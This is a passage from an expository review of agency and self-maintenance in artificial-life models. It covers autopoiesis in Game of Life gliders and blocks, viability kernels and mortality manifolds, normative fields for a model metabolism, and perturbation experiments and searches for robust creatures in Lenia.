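Busseniers and colleagues also describe each species as having the goal of remaining present. They treat the reactions that consume it as perturbations and the reactions that produce it as actions. Producing one species often requires consuming another, so these goals can conflict. In a self-maintaining set, all the species can remain present, and the researchers describe the species' goals as having become coordinated.

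Veloz identifies systems with organizations, so every system has at least the goal "to be a system". Other goals specify how the organization runs. A metabolism, for example, might overproduce biomass or keep certain reactions within a range of rates. Veloz recognises that the list of reactions is not enough to show that a goal is achievable, because the rules for reaction rates determine whether the necessary process can occur.

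Busseniers and colleagues contrast a goal with the resting place of a ball in a pit. The ball is at a natural equilibrium, whereas a goal state is far from equilibrium and takes a continual supply of energy to maintain. Their formal definitions do not require this energy supply. For example, the pair a → b and b → a is an organization, with v = (1, 1) when k₁ and k₂ are both positive, but it could be an ordinary reversible reaction in a sealed flask, which needs no energy to stay at equilibrium. If both reactions stopped there, the amounts of a and b would stay the same. An investigator who wants goals to require upkeep has to add that condition.

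### The glider as a network of processes

Chemical organization theory also leaves out space, and with it the self-made boundary that autopoiesis requires. Turney (2021), in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life*, quotes Randall Beer's two conditions for autopoiesis. The closure condition requires the processes to produce the components that keep them going. The boundary condition requires the processes to generate and maintain a boundary that helps make those processes possible.

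Beer began to apply these ideas to the glider in *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). His later analysis treats the Game of Life as a simple chemistry. Every 3 by 3 patch of cells is a process, with the nine cells as reactants and the next state of the middle cell as the product. A process can turn the middle cell on, turn it off, keep it on or keep it off. One process enables another if its product is one of the other's nine reactants.

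The glider's five live cells do not enclose anything, so Beer counts the 17 dead cells that touch them as the glider's boundary. Outside influences have to cross these dead cells before they reach a live cell.

Each of these 22 cells is the centre of one process. At every stage of the glider's cycle, three of the live cells stay alive and two die. One dead cell has all its neighbours inside the glider, and it stays dead. The other 16 dead cells have neighbours outside the glider, so their next states depend partly on the surroundings. Beer calls the processes centred on these cells partial processes. The two new cells that complete the next shape are always born among those 16, so the glider cannot take a step unless its surroundings allow the births.

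In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024), the full network has 5,912 dependency links and 352 processes, 22 for each of the 16 glider configurations. A glider in empty space passes through only four configurations, but the network covers all 16 because some disturbances turn one configuration into another without destroying the glider.

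Of the 352 processes, 32 enable nothing else in the network. They involve "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves, so they lie outside the closure. *Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) calculates that removing them leaves 320 processes and 5,608 links. Each of the 320 depends on other processes in the network and enables others.

The network records which processes enable which and how, but not their positions on the grid. Beer and colleagues wrote an algorithm that fits the processes together like a jigsaw puzzle and recovers the shapes of all 16 configurations. They then used the result to derive the glider's responses to perturbation and its viability region. So the network contains enough information to reconstruct the glider, as a description of its organization should.

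Gaul extends the method to larger neighbourhoods. In a version of Life where each cell has 120 neighbours, the network for one moving pattern has 1,539 processes and 137,323 links. Gaul also covers a rule in continuous space, where networks of separate processes become continuous objects. In each case the observer starts with a known pattern and works out its network, so the method checks candidates but does not find them.

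### The static block

A block meets Beer's conditions, just as a glider does. Its four live cells and twelve boundary cells form a 4 by 4 square, with one process for each cell. Each process enables itself and its neighbours in the square, giving 100 links, and every process belongs to the closure. Turney reports that Beer found blocks, blinkers and gliders to be autopoietic. Turney extends this, as a working hypothesis, to all the still, oscillating and moving patterns that emerge from random grids. One search program had found 159,347 types of these patterns.

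A pattern can meet the conditions without being robust. *Resilient Life* (2020) reports that few of the many autopoietic patterns researchers perturbed in the Game of Life were resilient.

The objection to counting blocks goes back to at least 1993, when Barry McMullin asked readers of an electronic newsletter, The Observer, whether blocks, blinkers and gliders were autopoietic. Conor Doherty replied that blinkers and gliders were, at least as patterns of information. He thought the block was closed but had no equivalent of a metabolism, which made it "more like a rock". The editor, Randy Whitaker, doubted that any of them qualified, because the computer keeps them going.

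Beer's chemistry makes the problem worse because it counts a cell that stays on as the product of a process, so even something that never changes is continually "producing" itself. Gaul concedes that this differs from real chemistry, since no component lasts longer than one step and each takes part in several reactions at once.

Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, examine a further requirement, precariousness. A precarious pattern would decay into its surroundings if the processes maintaining it stopped. They use the glider to illustrate three types of fragility, which they call systemic, processual and thermodynamic. For each type, they ask which aspects of the system are part of its definition, and which emerge and would disintegrate without continuing maintenance.

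This distinction gives a reasonable answer to Whitaker. The grid and its update rule are fixed, but so are the laws of chemistry, and a bacterium does not have to maintain those. Gliders and blocks are not written into the rule, and either can break up and leave an ordinary grid behind. According to Beer and colleagues, a system is systemically precarious because it can decay into an underlying substrate in this way. The tank model cannot fully represent such decay. Gaul points out that in models of this type the observer writes the organization into the equations, so it cannot strictly disintegrate, however low the concentration falls.

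Precariousness also excludes some cases that satisfy closure. Gaul is concerned with trivial networks in which no process really depends on any other. Suppose that in another grid world, every cell keeps its value forever. Four live cells in a square would look exactly like a block, and counting links between neighbouring processes in Beer's way would again give 16 processes and 100 links. But if an experimenter killed three of the cells, the fourth would remain. No cell depends on the others, so the square is not precarious.

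The block in Life is different, because a live cell there dies unless it has two or three live neighbours. If an experimenter forces one cell of the block to stay off, the other three survive and restore it once the experimenter lets go. If the experimenter forces two cells off, the other two die at the next step, leaving no live cells to restore the block. An undisturbed block would look the same in both worlds, so only interventions can reveal that it is precarious.

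So precariousness answers the charge that closure is trivial, but not Doherty's objection. It excludes the frozen square, but the block is precarious by the same standard as the glider, and Gaul explicitly includes motionless patterns among the precarious ones. What the block lacks is turnover:

| Candidate | State lost if upkeep stops | Upkeep stops if the pattern is removed | Replaces parts when undisturbed |
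|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | No | No upkeep | No |
| Square in the frozen world | No | No upkeep | No |
| Tank with steady inflow | Yes | No | Yes |
| Self-making chemical at 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Block | Yes | Yes | No |
| Glider | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An investigator could add turnover as a requirement. The glider would pass because it gains two live cells and loses two at every step. The blinker, a row of three live cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical, is a partial case because its middle cell never changes. But the requirement would also exclude the eater, which is as motionless as a block until a glider hits it, and which then rebuilds itself. The eater is one of the best examples of robustness in Life, so a test for self-maintenance that excludes it but includes the much more fragile glider is probably flawed.

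Requiring turnover would not limit the class to living things either. *The Whole Person. Towards a Naturalism of Minds and Persons* discusses the philosopher Mark Bickhard's example of a candle flame. The flame's heat vaporises wax, draws in oxygen through air currents, and keeps the temperature high enough for burning to continue. If the burning stops, so does the supply of vapour. The flame is precarious and constantly replaces its material, and Bickhard accepts it as self-maintaining, though far more limited than an organism. Excluding it would require another condition, such as a self-made boundary.

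*Pregnant Agencies* presents a more demanding notion of precariousness. It treats decay as secondary and holds that organisms are precarious mainly because of a tension between producing themselves and keeping themselves distinct from their surroundings. Too much of either would destroy the other, so the organism has to keep acting to balance them. This notion might well exclude blocks and flames, but an investigator could not apply it to an unfamiliar pattern without a procedure for measuring the tension, and none is given.

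Whether a pattern has repaired itself also depends on when it counts as the same pattern. Beer and colleagues treat a pattern as destroyed if anything disrupts its organization to any degree. By that rule, a block that loses a cell is destroyed, and the block that appears one step later is a new one. An eater would likewise be destroyed every time it absorbed a glider. Beer and colleagues note that an observer could instead count a pattern as surviving if it re-formed immediately after a disruption. An eater takes several steps to recover, so counting it as self-maintaining requires allowing a longer interruption and stating how long.

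## Mapping the limits of survival

A system in an attractor's basin reaches the attractor if nothing interrupts it, but an organism can die on the way. For example, a fever that would have subsided by itself may kill the patient at its peak. After finding a candidate agent's attractor and measuring its basin, an investigator therefore still has to find out which starting states lead to death.

### Dying inside the basin

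Let u be the amount by which some vital quantity differs from its normal value, and suppose it behaves like a damped spring:

u″ + 0.2u′ + u = 0.

Every starting state leads to rest at u = 0, so the basin is the whole plane of positions and velocities. Each swing goes 0.729 times as far as the one before, in the opposite direction.

Suppose the organism dies if u ever falls below −0.6. If u starts at rest at 1, it would swing to about −0.73, so it crosses the limit after 2.6 units of time and the organism dies. If u starts at rest at 0.8, it gets no lower than −0.58, and the organism survives because all the later swings are smaller. The starting value that separates these two outcomes is 0.6/0.729, or about 0.82.

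Measuring the basin would not show which starts survive. For starts at rest, spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the basin stability is 1, but only 82% survive. Distance from the limit does not predict survival either, since the fatal start at 1 is farther from −0.6 than the safe start at 0.8.

### Essential variables

The idea of a fatal limit on a few variables comes from Ashby, who wanted an objective way to tell a live horse from a dead one. He proposed that an animal survives as long as certain essential variables stay within physiological limits. Cutting a man's hair from 4 inches to 1 makes no difference to his survival, but a fall in his systolic blood pressure from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30 will soon kill him. The essential variables are closely linked. If a rat's pulse stops, its breathing soon stops too, its temperature falls to that of the room, and bacteria multiply in its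 tissues.

Ashby thought an investigator could discover these variables without prior knowledge of physiology, by starting members of a species from many different states and watching what follows. The animal recovers from large changes in some variables, but after large changes in others, the deviations grow until it has turned into something very different. This ranks the variables only roughly by importance, which was enough for Ashby's purposes.

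The method needs many similar individuals and an observer who can recognise when one has become "very different", so it is harder to apply to a single unfamiliar pattern. It also requires some individuals to actually die, because the limit at −0.6 does not appear in the equation for u, under which every deviation decays.

### Viability kernels

Organisms can also act to save themselves. Suppose that the organism can push u up or down with a force c of at most 0.1:

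u″ + 0.2u′ + u = c.

If the organism pushes upwards throughout the first swing, it can survive a start from rest at any value up to 1.06, including the start at 1 that was previously fatal.

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin (1982), in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory*, introduced a general treatment of such problems, with economies as his main example. Let K be the set of states within the limits. The viability kernel of K is the set of states from which at least one available course of action keeps the system in K for ever. Monnet, Ninin and Jaulin, in *Viability Kernel Approximation*, give a compact formula, which in the present notation is

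Viab(K) = {x ∈ K : for some choice of c over time, φ(t, x, c) ∈ K for all t ≥ 0},

where φ(t, x, c) is the state at time t.

Aubin says a system is in crisis when it reaches the edge of K with an outward velocity. It must then find a different action that turns it back or change the limits themselves, and if both fail it "dies". In the example, a push changes the velocity only gradually, so an organism at −0.6 that is still moving downwards will die whatever it does. The kernel excludes that state and all earlier states from which crossing the edge is unavoidable.

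If the pushes come from the surroundings instead, the relevant set is the invariance kernel, which *Viability and Capturability* (Aubin, 2011) defines as the set of states from which every possible course of events stays in K. This set is empty here. Pushes that always act in the direction of motion build up the swings towards a size of 0.64 and kill even an organism that starts at rest at 0, on its fifth downward swing. A steady push of the same strength would only move its resting place by 0.1. Whether any start counts as safe, including the start at 1, therefore depends on whether we assign the pushes to the agent or to its environment.

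Replacing a continuous rule with a stepwise one can also change both kernels completely. Under dx/dt = rx(1 − x), a system that starts between 0 and 1 stays there for every r ≥ 0. Aubin compares this with the stepwise rule x(t+1) = rx(t)(1 − x(t)). With r = 5, a system that starts between about 0.28 and 0.72 leaves the interval at the first step, and systems from other starting points leave at later steps. Infinitely many starting points keep the system in the interval forever, but their total length is zero.

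### Tracing the border between life and death

Kernels can be found by brute-force computation, but a list of safe states doesn't explain why they are safe. In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) offer a method for ordinary differential equations that finds the borders between states with different fates. They argue that earlier methods relied on sampling many starting states, did not clearly extend to many variables, or could handle only one agent.

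The method starts with the viability region V, the set of states in which every essential variable is within its limits. Other variables, such as the agent's position, can take any value. If F(x) is the velocity of the state at x and n(x) is the direction that points straight out of V, the agent dies when

x is on the boundary of V and F(x)·n(x) > 0.

Death is the instant the agent's state leaves V. The equations then stop applying, and the model deletes the agent's variables. Dying happens before that, inside V, and can take a long time.

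A state in V is asymptotically viable if an agent starting there never dies, and transiently viable if the agent dies after a finite time. In the spring example with no pushes, u = 1 at rest is transiently viable and u = 0.8 at rest is asymptotically viable. McShaffrey and Beer focus mostly on robust cases, where all sufficiently close starting states have the same fate, because nobody can measure or set up a state exactly.

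The border can be found by looking for points where the flow is tangent to the boundary, F(x)·n(x) = 0. Along a smooth stretch of boundary, these points separate places where the agent dies at once from places where it moves back inside. A tangent point from which the agent survives is called a mortality point. The spring has one tangent point, at u = −0.6 with zero velocity. It is a mortality point because the spring swings from there up to 0.44 and is never in danger again.

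The investigator then runs the equations backwards from the mortality point, which gives in one calculation the whole border that sampling would only approximate. The backward path passes through u = 0.82 at rest and, further back, meets the limit at −0.6 with an upward velocity of 0.88. McShaffrey and Beer call such a path a mortality manifold. The organism survives from any state between this curve and the limit, and dies from any state in V outside the curve. The curve crosses u = 0, the organism's normal value, at a downward velocity of 0.70 and an upward velocity of 0.95, which are the limits on how hard a blow the organism can survive there.

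A tangent point is irrelevant if the agent leaves it and later dies by crossing the same stretch of boundary, because the states on both sides of the backward path then have the same fate. With three variables, the tangent points form curves and the mortality manifolds are surfaces.

### A cell with three ways to die

The simplest of McShaffrey and Beer's worked models is a cell that contains two chemicals, each of which speeds up the production of the other from food. With their parameter values, the concentrations m₁ and m₂ obey

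dm₁/dt = 1.12 m₂³/(64 + m₂³) − 0.05m₁
dm₂/dt = 0.24 m₁³/(64 + m₁³) − 0.05m₂.

The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1, and it bursts if the total exceeds 20. These three limits make V a triangle. McShaffrey and Beer first simulated a million starting states for 800 time units. They found one region of starting states where the cell survived and three where it died, one for each limit.

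An ordinary search for attractors explains only one of the borders. The cell has a stable state at (13.81, 4.69) and a saddle at (4.01, 2.41). A saddle is a fixed point that attracts along one direction and repels along another. The states that flow into it form a curve that separates cells that survive from cells that run out of the second chemical.

The total at the stable state is 18.5, not far below the bursting limit of 20, so a cell can burst on its way there. For example, a cell that starts at (10, 9) has a total of 19. Initially, the first chemical increases faster than the second declines, and the total reaches 20 after about 3.7 units of time. Without the limit, the cell would have gone on to the stable state.

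On the bursting limit, the flow is tangent at (14.84, 5.16), where the first chemical rises exactly as fast as the second falls. A cell there survives, so this is a mortality point, and the path traced back in time from it separates the cells that survive from those that burst. Each lower limit also has a tangent point, but neither is a mortality point. At (0.1, 0.66), for example, the first chemical is momentarily steady but the second is falling, so the first then starts to fall too and the cell dies.

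The last border separates states from which the cell dies by running out of the first chemical from those where it runs out of the second. This border is the backward path from the corner (0.1, 0.1), where both chemicals drop below their limits at the same moment. McShaffrey and Beer call the corner an ordering point and the path an ordering manifold. The cause of death can matter in biology, because a cell that dismantles itself in a controlled way affects its neighbours differently from one that breaks down.

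| Border | Where it comes from | Fates on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary basin boundary | States that flow into the saddle | Survival, or loss of the second chemical |
| Mortality manifold | Backwards from (14.84, 5.16) | Survival, or bursting |
| Ordering manifold | Backwards from (0.1, 0.1) | Loss of the first chemical, or of the second |

In a second model, the cell moves along a line between two foods, towards whichever one supplies the chemical it has less of. McShaffrey and Beer simulated a million starts at each of nine positions. These nine million runs missed two thin fatal regions that the mortality manifolds revealed.

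### When another agent dies first

In a model with several agents, the death of one changes the equations for the rest. McShaffrey and Beer's third model has two cells, each with one chemical whose level must stay between 0.1 and 10. The second cell promotes the first cell's production, and the first inhibits the second's. While both cells are alive, their levels can settle at (7.17, 4.71).

The first cell cannot survive without the second. If the concentration of its chemical is below 2.49 when it is left alone, the chemical runs out. If the concentration is above 2.49, it rises toward about 12.4, and the cell dies when it passes the upper limit of 10. The second cell can survive alone, at a concentration of 8.77, but only if its concentration is above 3.15 when the first cell dies.

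To find which joint starting states save the second cell, the investigator runs the two-cell equations backwards from the state in which the first cell dies when the second is at exactly 3.15. The resulting curve, a collapse manifold, separates the starting states that leave a survivor from those that leave none.

The first cell cannot survive alone, so McShaffrey and Beer treat the pair's stable state as a joint achievement, although people usually think of homeostasis as a property of one organism.

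The method becomes harder to use as systems grow. The number of possible combinations of living agents doubles with every agent added, so ten agents have 1,024. Computing surfaces in high-dimensional state spaces is, in general, an unsolved problem, and McShaffrey and Beer have not worked out what happens in chaotic systems. Noise eventually carries every agent over a limit, which makes the whole region transiently viable. In early tests with low to moderate noise, the mortality manifolds blurred into bands across which the expected lifespan changed steeply, so they could still be used to separate states with long expected lifespans from states with short ones.

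### Limits from the modeller and limits from the pattern

The modeller chose the limits in these models, and small changes to them can reverse the results. If the single cell burst at a total of 18.4 instead of 20, it could not reach its stable state and almost every starting state would lead to death, even though the chemistry would be the same.

McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2025), in *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology*, found little consistency in how researchers choose such limits. Models of cell death often treat life and death as two attractors without specifying when the cell is dead, so they don't account for cells that exceed their limits long before reaching either attractor. Experimenters have a similar problem because they measure signs of death. For example, biologists used to think that a cell was certain to die once the outer membranes of its mitochondria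 became porous, but more recent work shows that it can recover if enough mitochondria survive.

McShaffrey and colleagues call limits of this kind extrinsic. An intrinsic limit arises because the processes that regenerate the organism break down. Beer and colleagues derived an intrinsic limit for the glider in the Game of Life from its network of processes. They considered patches of 78 cells, each with room for a glider, the cells immediately around it, and a further layer outside those. The outer layer matters because it helps determine the next states of the cells the glider moves into.

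The 78 cells have 2⁷⁸ possible configurations, or about 3 × 10²³. About 1.44 × 10¹⁷ of them contain a central glider, and these make up the glider's viability region. In about 1.83 × 10¹⁴ of those, or 0.13%, a glider is still there at the next step. Beer and colleagues call these configurations the interior of the region. The other 99.87% are its boundary, where the glider is about to disintegrate.

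The 0.13% gives every configuration equal weight, so it would be the glider's chance of surviving one step only if each surrounding cell were independently as likely to be live as dead. A glider in empty space is certain to survive, but empty surroundings count as only one configuration for each form of the glider. Being in the interior guarantees survival for only one step, since something from outside the patch may arrive and destroy the glider at the next.

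The glider's boundary also differs from an imposed one because it consists of the configurations in which the next step destroys the glider. A system at an imposed limit may be moving outwards, inwards or along the limit. The glider also has no fixed list of essential variables. Which cells matter depends on the change it is about to undergo, and some of them belong to its surroundings. Beer and colleagues add that the glider cannot sense the outer layer of cells, although that layer helps to determine whether it survives. This counts against theories in which an organism adapts by detecting how close it is to the edge of its viability region.

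Deriving the region from the pattern still left some choices to the observer. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that a looser criterion of death, under which a glider that immediately re-formed would not count as dead, would move the boundary. The derivation is still better than a threshold such as 0.1, because once the observer decides what counts as the same glider, the rules of the Game of Life determine everything else.

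### Better and worse states

A line between life and death treats all living states as equally good. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, wanted a graded measure that would allow for mistakes from which an organism can recover. They also wanted the limits to come from the organism's own chemistry. Their model is a simple metabolism in which a chemical A makes more of itself from food F:

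dA/dt = −0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A.

This example reuses the self-making chemical A in the tank, with different numbers and a food supply F that can vary. At F = 1.4, the amount of A settles at 7.57 if it starts above 1.76, and otherwise falls to 0. If F stays below about 1.095, A falls to 0 from any starting amount.

Barandiaran and Egbert divide the living states, those with A above 0, into three regions. In the viable region, the metabolism will survive if the food supply stays as it is. In the precarious region, it will die unless the food supply improves. In the terminal region, no possible change in the food supply can save it. A state with A = 4 is viable at F = 1.4 and precarious at F = 1. The unstable steady state forms the border between viable and precarious states, so this border follows from the chemistry.

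The normative field assigns each precarious state the smallest steady increase in F that would bring the metabolism into the viable region before it became terminal. A small increase is enough if A is plentiful, because A takes some time to run down, but the increase has to be large if both A and F are low. The field therefore shows which direction of change is good for the metabolism and how urgently it needs that change.

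The terminal region depends on more than the chemistry. It exists only because something limits how fast F can rise, and Barandiaran and Egbert suggest the permeability of a cell's membrane as an example. Without such a limit, a large enough jump in F would save any metabolism with some A left, so no living state would be terminal. With the limit in place, and if changes in F are the available actions, the viable and precarious states together correspond to the viability kernel in Aubin's scheme.

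To study behaviour, Barandiaran and Egbert put the metabolism in a cell that moves towards a peak of food. At a distance x from the peak, F = 2e^(−x²), and the cell approaches the peak at a speed of 0.1x. They define norm-following behaviour as behaviour whose effects correlate positively with the normative field. Two starts with A = 4 show why this is different from success:

- At F = 1, the cell would die if it stayed where it was. As it moves, F rises to 1.13 within one unit of time while A falls only to about 3.8. The cell is then in the viable region and survives.
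- At F = 0.5, the cell moves in the right direction too, but after two units of time F is only 0.79 and A has fallen to 0.91. Even at the peak, a cell with less than 1.09 cannot recover, so it dies.

Barandiaran and Egbert divide the cell's precarious states into an adaptive region, where its behaviour can save it, and a futile region, where its behaviour cannot. A cell in the futile region dies even though it follows the norm.

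They also simulated cells that move less reliably, like the bacterium *E. coli*. Such a cell keeps going straight while the food seems to be increasing and turns in a random direction when it seems to be decreasing, but it sometimes misjudges the change. One of the three cells they describe died. Another moved away from the food while the cell was precarious, recovered, left the viable region again and then returned. A simple line between life and death would show only that this cell survived, but the normative field also shows its two mistakes.

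The cell's movements depend only on F. They would be the same whether A was abundant or nearly gone, so the metabolism that establishes the norm doesn't influence the behaviour that conforms to it. This works because in this model more food is always better. Barandiaran and Egbert concede that a system which follows norms blindly in this way may not be an agent in the full sense. They propose making the movement depend on A as well, as they had done in earlier models, and cite experiments in which the movements of many species of bacteria depend on their metabolism.

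## Perturbing the candidate to see how it responds

Investigators disturb a candidate agent and record whether it survives and how it responds, because a map of the states that lead to death does not show what the candidate does to avoid them. Maturana and Varela called the set of disturbances that a self-maintaining pattern survives its cognitive domain. A full description of the domain includes the pattern's response to each disturbance. "Cognitive" has a very broad meaning here, since a pattern can have a cognitive domain without a nervous system.

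### Every neighbourhood of a glider

The glider is so simple that Beer, in a 2014 study, could work out its response to every possible set of surroundings. A glider's five live cells and 17 boundary cells have 24 other cells around them. Each of the 24 can be live or dead, which gives 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings. Beer tried them all on both of the glider's forms, with the rest of the grid empty, and checked whether a glider was there one step later.

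| Response | Shape at step 0 | Shape at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Moves on as if undisturbed | 8,320 | 15,456 |
| Keeps its direction but skips a step of its cycle | 21,112 | 0 |
| Reverses direction | 43,008 | 0 |
| Turns through a right angle | 0 | 7,040 |
| Stops being a glider | 16,704,776 | 16,754,720 |

The glider survives 0.43% of the surroundings in one of its forms and 0.13% in the other. The average is about twice the share that Beer and colleagues later found when they also varied a second ring of cells.

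Four live cells are enough to reverse a glider that is moving down and to the right:

```
before    after
#.#..#    ......
...#..    ...#..
.###.#    ..##..
.....#    ..#.#.
```

The glider's cells are in the second, third and fourth columns, and none of the other four live cells touches them. One step later the grid contains only a glider moving up and to the left. If the cell in the top left corner had been dead, the next grid would have had six live cells and no glider. The four surrounding cells die in the same step that the glider reverses, so it has nothing to retreat from, even though the reversal looks like a retreat.

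The response also depends on the glider's state. Every arrangement that makes the step-0 shape skip a step would destroy the step-1 shape.

Most gliders that survive one step do not last much longer. When Beer let the grid run undisturbed, only 4,458 of the 72,440 survivors lasted a second step, and 2,241 lasted more than ten. A cognitive domain therefore has to be defined over a time horizon, just as an attractor does in a noisy world. The domain also soon becomes too large to list, because adding the next ring of 32 cells would multiply the number of surroundings by about four billion.

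### Hiding part of the world from Lenia's creatures

A pattern can reverse direction without avoiding harm. Cool and colleagues tested four moving patterns, which they call creatures, for avoidance in Lenia, a version of Life with continuous cell values.

Each cell in Lenia has a value A between 0 and 1. At every step the cell takes a weighted average U of the values around it. The weights K depend only on distance and add up to 1. A growth function G then converts U into growth or decay:

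new A = A + Δt × G(U), cut off at 0 and 1.

Cool and colleagues masked parts of the grid so that they supplied no information to this rule. If B is 1 for a masked cell and 0 for a visible one, the average becomes

U = (weighted sum of A × (1 − B)) / (weighted sum of (1 − B)).

Suppose that 40% of a cell's weights fall on masked cells, and that the visible cells contribute 0.12 to the sum. The masked rule gives U = 0.12/0.6 = 0.2, whereas treating the masked cells as empty would give 0.12. This is equivalent to assuming that the masked cells have the same average value as the visible ones. The mask disturbs a creature because this assumption is usually wrong.

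To decide whether a disturbed creature has recovered, Cool and colleagues list the values of its active cells, meaning those above 0, from highest to lowest. They trim the lists or extend them with zeros to a common length m, then average the differences between two lists a and b:

d(a, b) = (1/m) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

For example, the lists (0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) are about 0.07 apart. This distance ignores where the cells are, so shuffling a creature's cells would leave it at distance zero from the original. Cool and colleagues acknowledge that different patterns can have the same list, but they report that the distance still reliably separates a creature from an empty grid, from runaway growth and from a creature that has turned into something else.

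They took 5,400 snapshots of each undisturbed creature, found its typical list, and recorded the farthest any snapshot strayed from it. A disturbed creature has recovered if its average distance from the typical list over five consecutive steps is below that maximum. It is dead if its cell values add up to less than 0.01. Any other outcome counts as a failure to recover.

In *Exploring the Adaptive Behaviors of Particle Lenia*, Horibe, Suzuki and colleagues (2023) regard having several stable arrangements as a sign of adaptivity, rather than treating a change of form as a failure. In their system, each of 200 particles moves down the slope of an energy field that the particles jointly create. After 4,000 steps, the researchers stretched the whole arrangement to twice its width, then ran the system for another 6,000 steps. In 100 runs, the particles had settled into three kinds of arrangement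 before the stretch, and afterwards they all converged on a rotating pattern with nearly the same energy. By Cool and colleagues' criterion, an arrangement that turned into the rotating pattern would not have recovered. This stricter criterion seems better for finding agents, because even a ball on the two-dip track has more than one place to settle.

In their main experiment, Cool and colleagues started each of four creatures at the centre of ten environments with masked regions of various shapes and sizes. They ran each creature for 2,000 steps from each of 360 headings in every environment, for a total of 14,400 runs. They then tested sensitivity across each creature's body by placing a permanent mask of 3 by 3 cells at every active cell in turn.

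| Creature | Among masked regions | With a small mask on its body |
|---|---|---|
| O2u (the "Orbium") | Turns away as it approaches; survives longest on average | Dies if the mask is at the centre of its front edge or in part of its core |
| K4s | Often follows an edge, then leaves in a new direction; sometimes collapses and re-forms facing backwards | Dies at a few places, which lie behind areas that cause large turns |
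| K6s | Often follows edges and withstands long exposure | Never dies, but at some places changes form or grows without limit |
| S1s | Dies on contact | Dies at most places along its front |

O2u, K4s and K6s tended to turn away from masked regions, although nobody had designed them to. Cool and colleagues call this "agnosiophobia", or fear of the unknown.

A map of the creatures' paths could exaggerate a tendency to turn away from masks. Even if creatures turned at random, those that turned towards a mask would be more likely to die, so most of the long paths on the map would lead away from masks. The test with small masks makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. A mask on one side of a creature generally made it turn towards the other side.

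Large turns occurred only after long recoveries in which the creature became badly distorted, but many such recoveries produced hardly any turn. The places where a mask caused large turns were next to those where the creature died or failed to recover.

### Why the creatures turn

Cool and colleagues attribute the turning to the creature's free heading and the shape of its basin of attraction. Because the heading is free, nothing restores it after a disturbance. But the creature turns only if the disturbance sends it along a path on which its heading changes before its form recovers. They propose that these paths run close to the edge of the basin.

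We would expect slow recovery there. The self-making chemical also takes much longer to recover from a concentration just inside the edge of its basin than from one farther in.

The positions of the masks also support the proposal. Two masks on neighbouring cells disturb a creature in almost the same way, so if one kills it and the other makes it turn around, the edge of the basin probably lies between the two resulting states. This evidence is indirect, because Cool and colleagues did not locate the edge, and the masks were permanent, so each mask also changed the rule that applied to the creature while the creature was near it.

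This account explains the differences between the creatures fairly well. S1s has a free heading, but a mask ahead of it usually reaches a fatal area before it can cause a turn. O2u's fatal core sits behind areas that cause turns, so a mask that it approaches at an angle turns it before reaching the core. K6s has no fatal areas at this scale, and its turns are weak.

The account does not explain why the creatures turn away from masks rather than towards them. Cool and colleagues say that turning away is a property of each creature and was not guaranteed. A creature might have a free heading and the same slow, distorted recoveries but turn the wrong way and die. They also cannot predict from a rule whether its creatures will avoid masks.

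The experiments show that the turns are systematic and often help the creature survive, but not that the creature turns because doing so helps. The evidence also comes from only four creatures and one kind of disturbance. Cool and colleagues still hope that the shape of a basin could eventually be used to measure goal-directedness.

### Searching for patterns that can pass obstacles

Cool and colleagues took their creatures from an existing catalogue. In *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025) instead searched for Lenia rules that would produce robust creatures. They added a separate layer of obstacles, which destroy any part of a pattern that enters them. Obstacles act only at short range, so a pattern can't respond to an obstacle until the obstacle has begun to deform it.

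The search adjusts the 132 numbers that define a rule, along with a starting patch of 40 by 40 cells. It begins with 40 random settings, records how far each pattern travels, and then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a target position, usually a little farther away than earlier patterns have reached.
2. Find the stored setting whose pattern came closest to that target.
3. Adjust the setting by gradient descent, so that the pattern ends up nearer the target.
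4. Test the new setting among random obstacles and store the result.

The half of the grid nearest the start has no obstacles, so the early rounds produce patterns that hold together and move. Later rounds improve them until they can also cross the half with obstacles. The adjustments use several random obstacle layouts, so a pattern cannot succeed just by fitting one.

Hamon and colleagues called a pattern a sensorimotor agent only if it remained a single stable object for longer than the training runs, travelled a minimum distance, and survived at least 95% of the obstacle layouts. The obstacle test estimates part of the cognitive domain by sampling, because nobody could list every disturbance in Lenia.

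Hamon and colleagues ran the search ten times and compared it with random sampling that used the same number of simulations, about 117,000 in total.

| | Directed search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Settings produced | 1,600 | 117,000 |
| Stable moving patterns | 486 | 30 |
| Patterns that also passed the obstacle test | 261 | 20 |

Nine of the ten searches found at least one pattern that passed every test. For the same number of simulations, the directed search found 13 times as many such patterns as random sampling. Many of the 261 patterns are probably closely related, since each round starts from an earlier result.

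The directed search did better than random sampling mainly because it found more moving patterns. The moving patterns that random sampling found were somewhat more likely to pass the obstacle test (20 of 30, against 261 of 486 for the directed search). This comparison is a little unfair to the directed search, because its total includes patterns from the early rounds, which had no obstacles. The directed search's patterns were generally faster among obstacles.

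A search that rewards crossing obstacles should produce patterns that cross them, so disturbances absent from the search are more informative tests. Hamon and colleagues gave their ten best patterns 45 such tests, with ten runs of each. The patterns nearly always survived among as many as 48 obstacles, and they tolerated moderate noise and large changes of scale. But fast-moving obstacles often killed them, and so did some simple changes to the starting patch, such as replacing it with a small symmetrical disc.

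In another test, Hamon and colleagues deleted part of a pattern with no obstacle nearby. The pattern rebuilt itself and changed direction, so the turn doesn't require an obstacle. It seems to be a by-product of repair, much as in Cool and colleagues' creatures.

Only the search used the target positions. A finished pattern keeps moving and repairs itself, but it has no destination and would go straight past any of those positions. It is an agent only if we accept Hamon and colleagues' definition, which requires self-maintenance and useful behaviour but doesn't require the pattern to have its own goal.

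### Scrambling the link between a system and its environment

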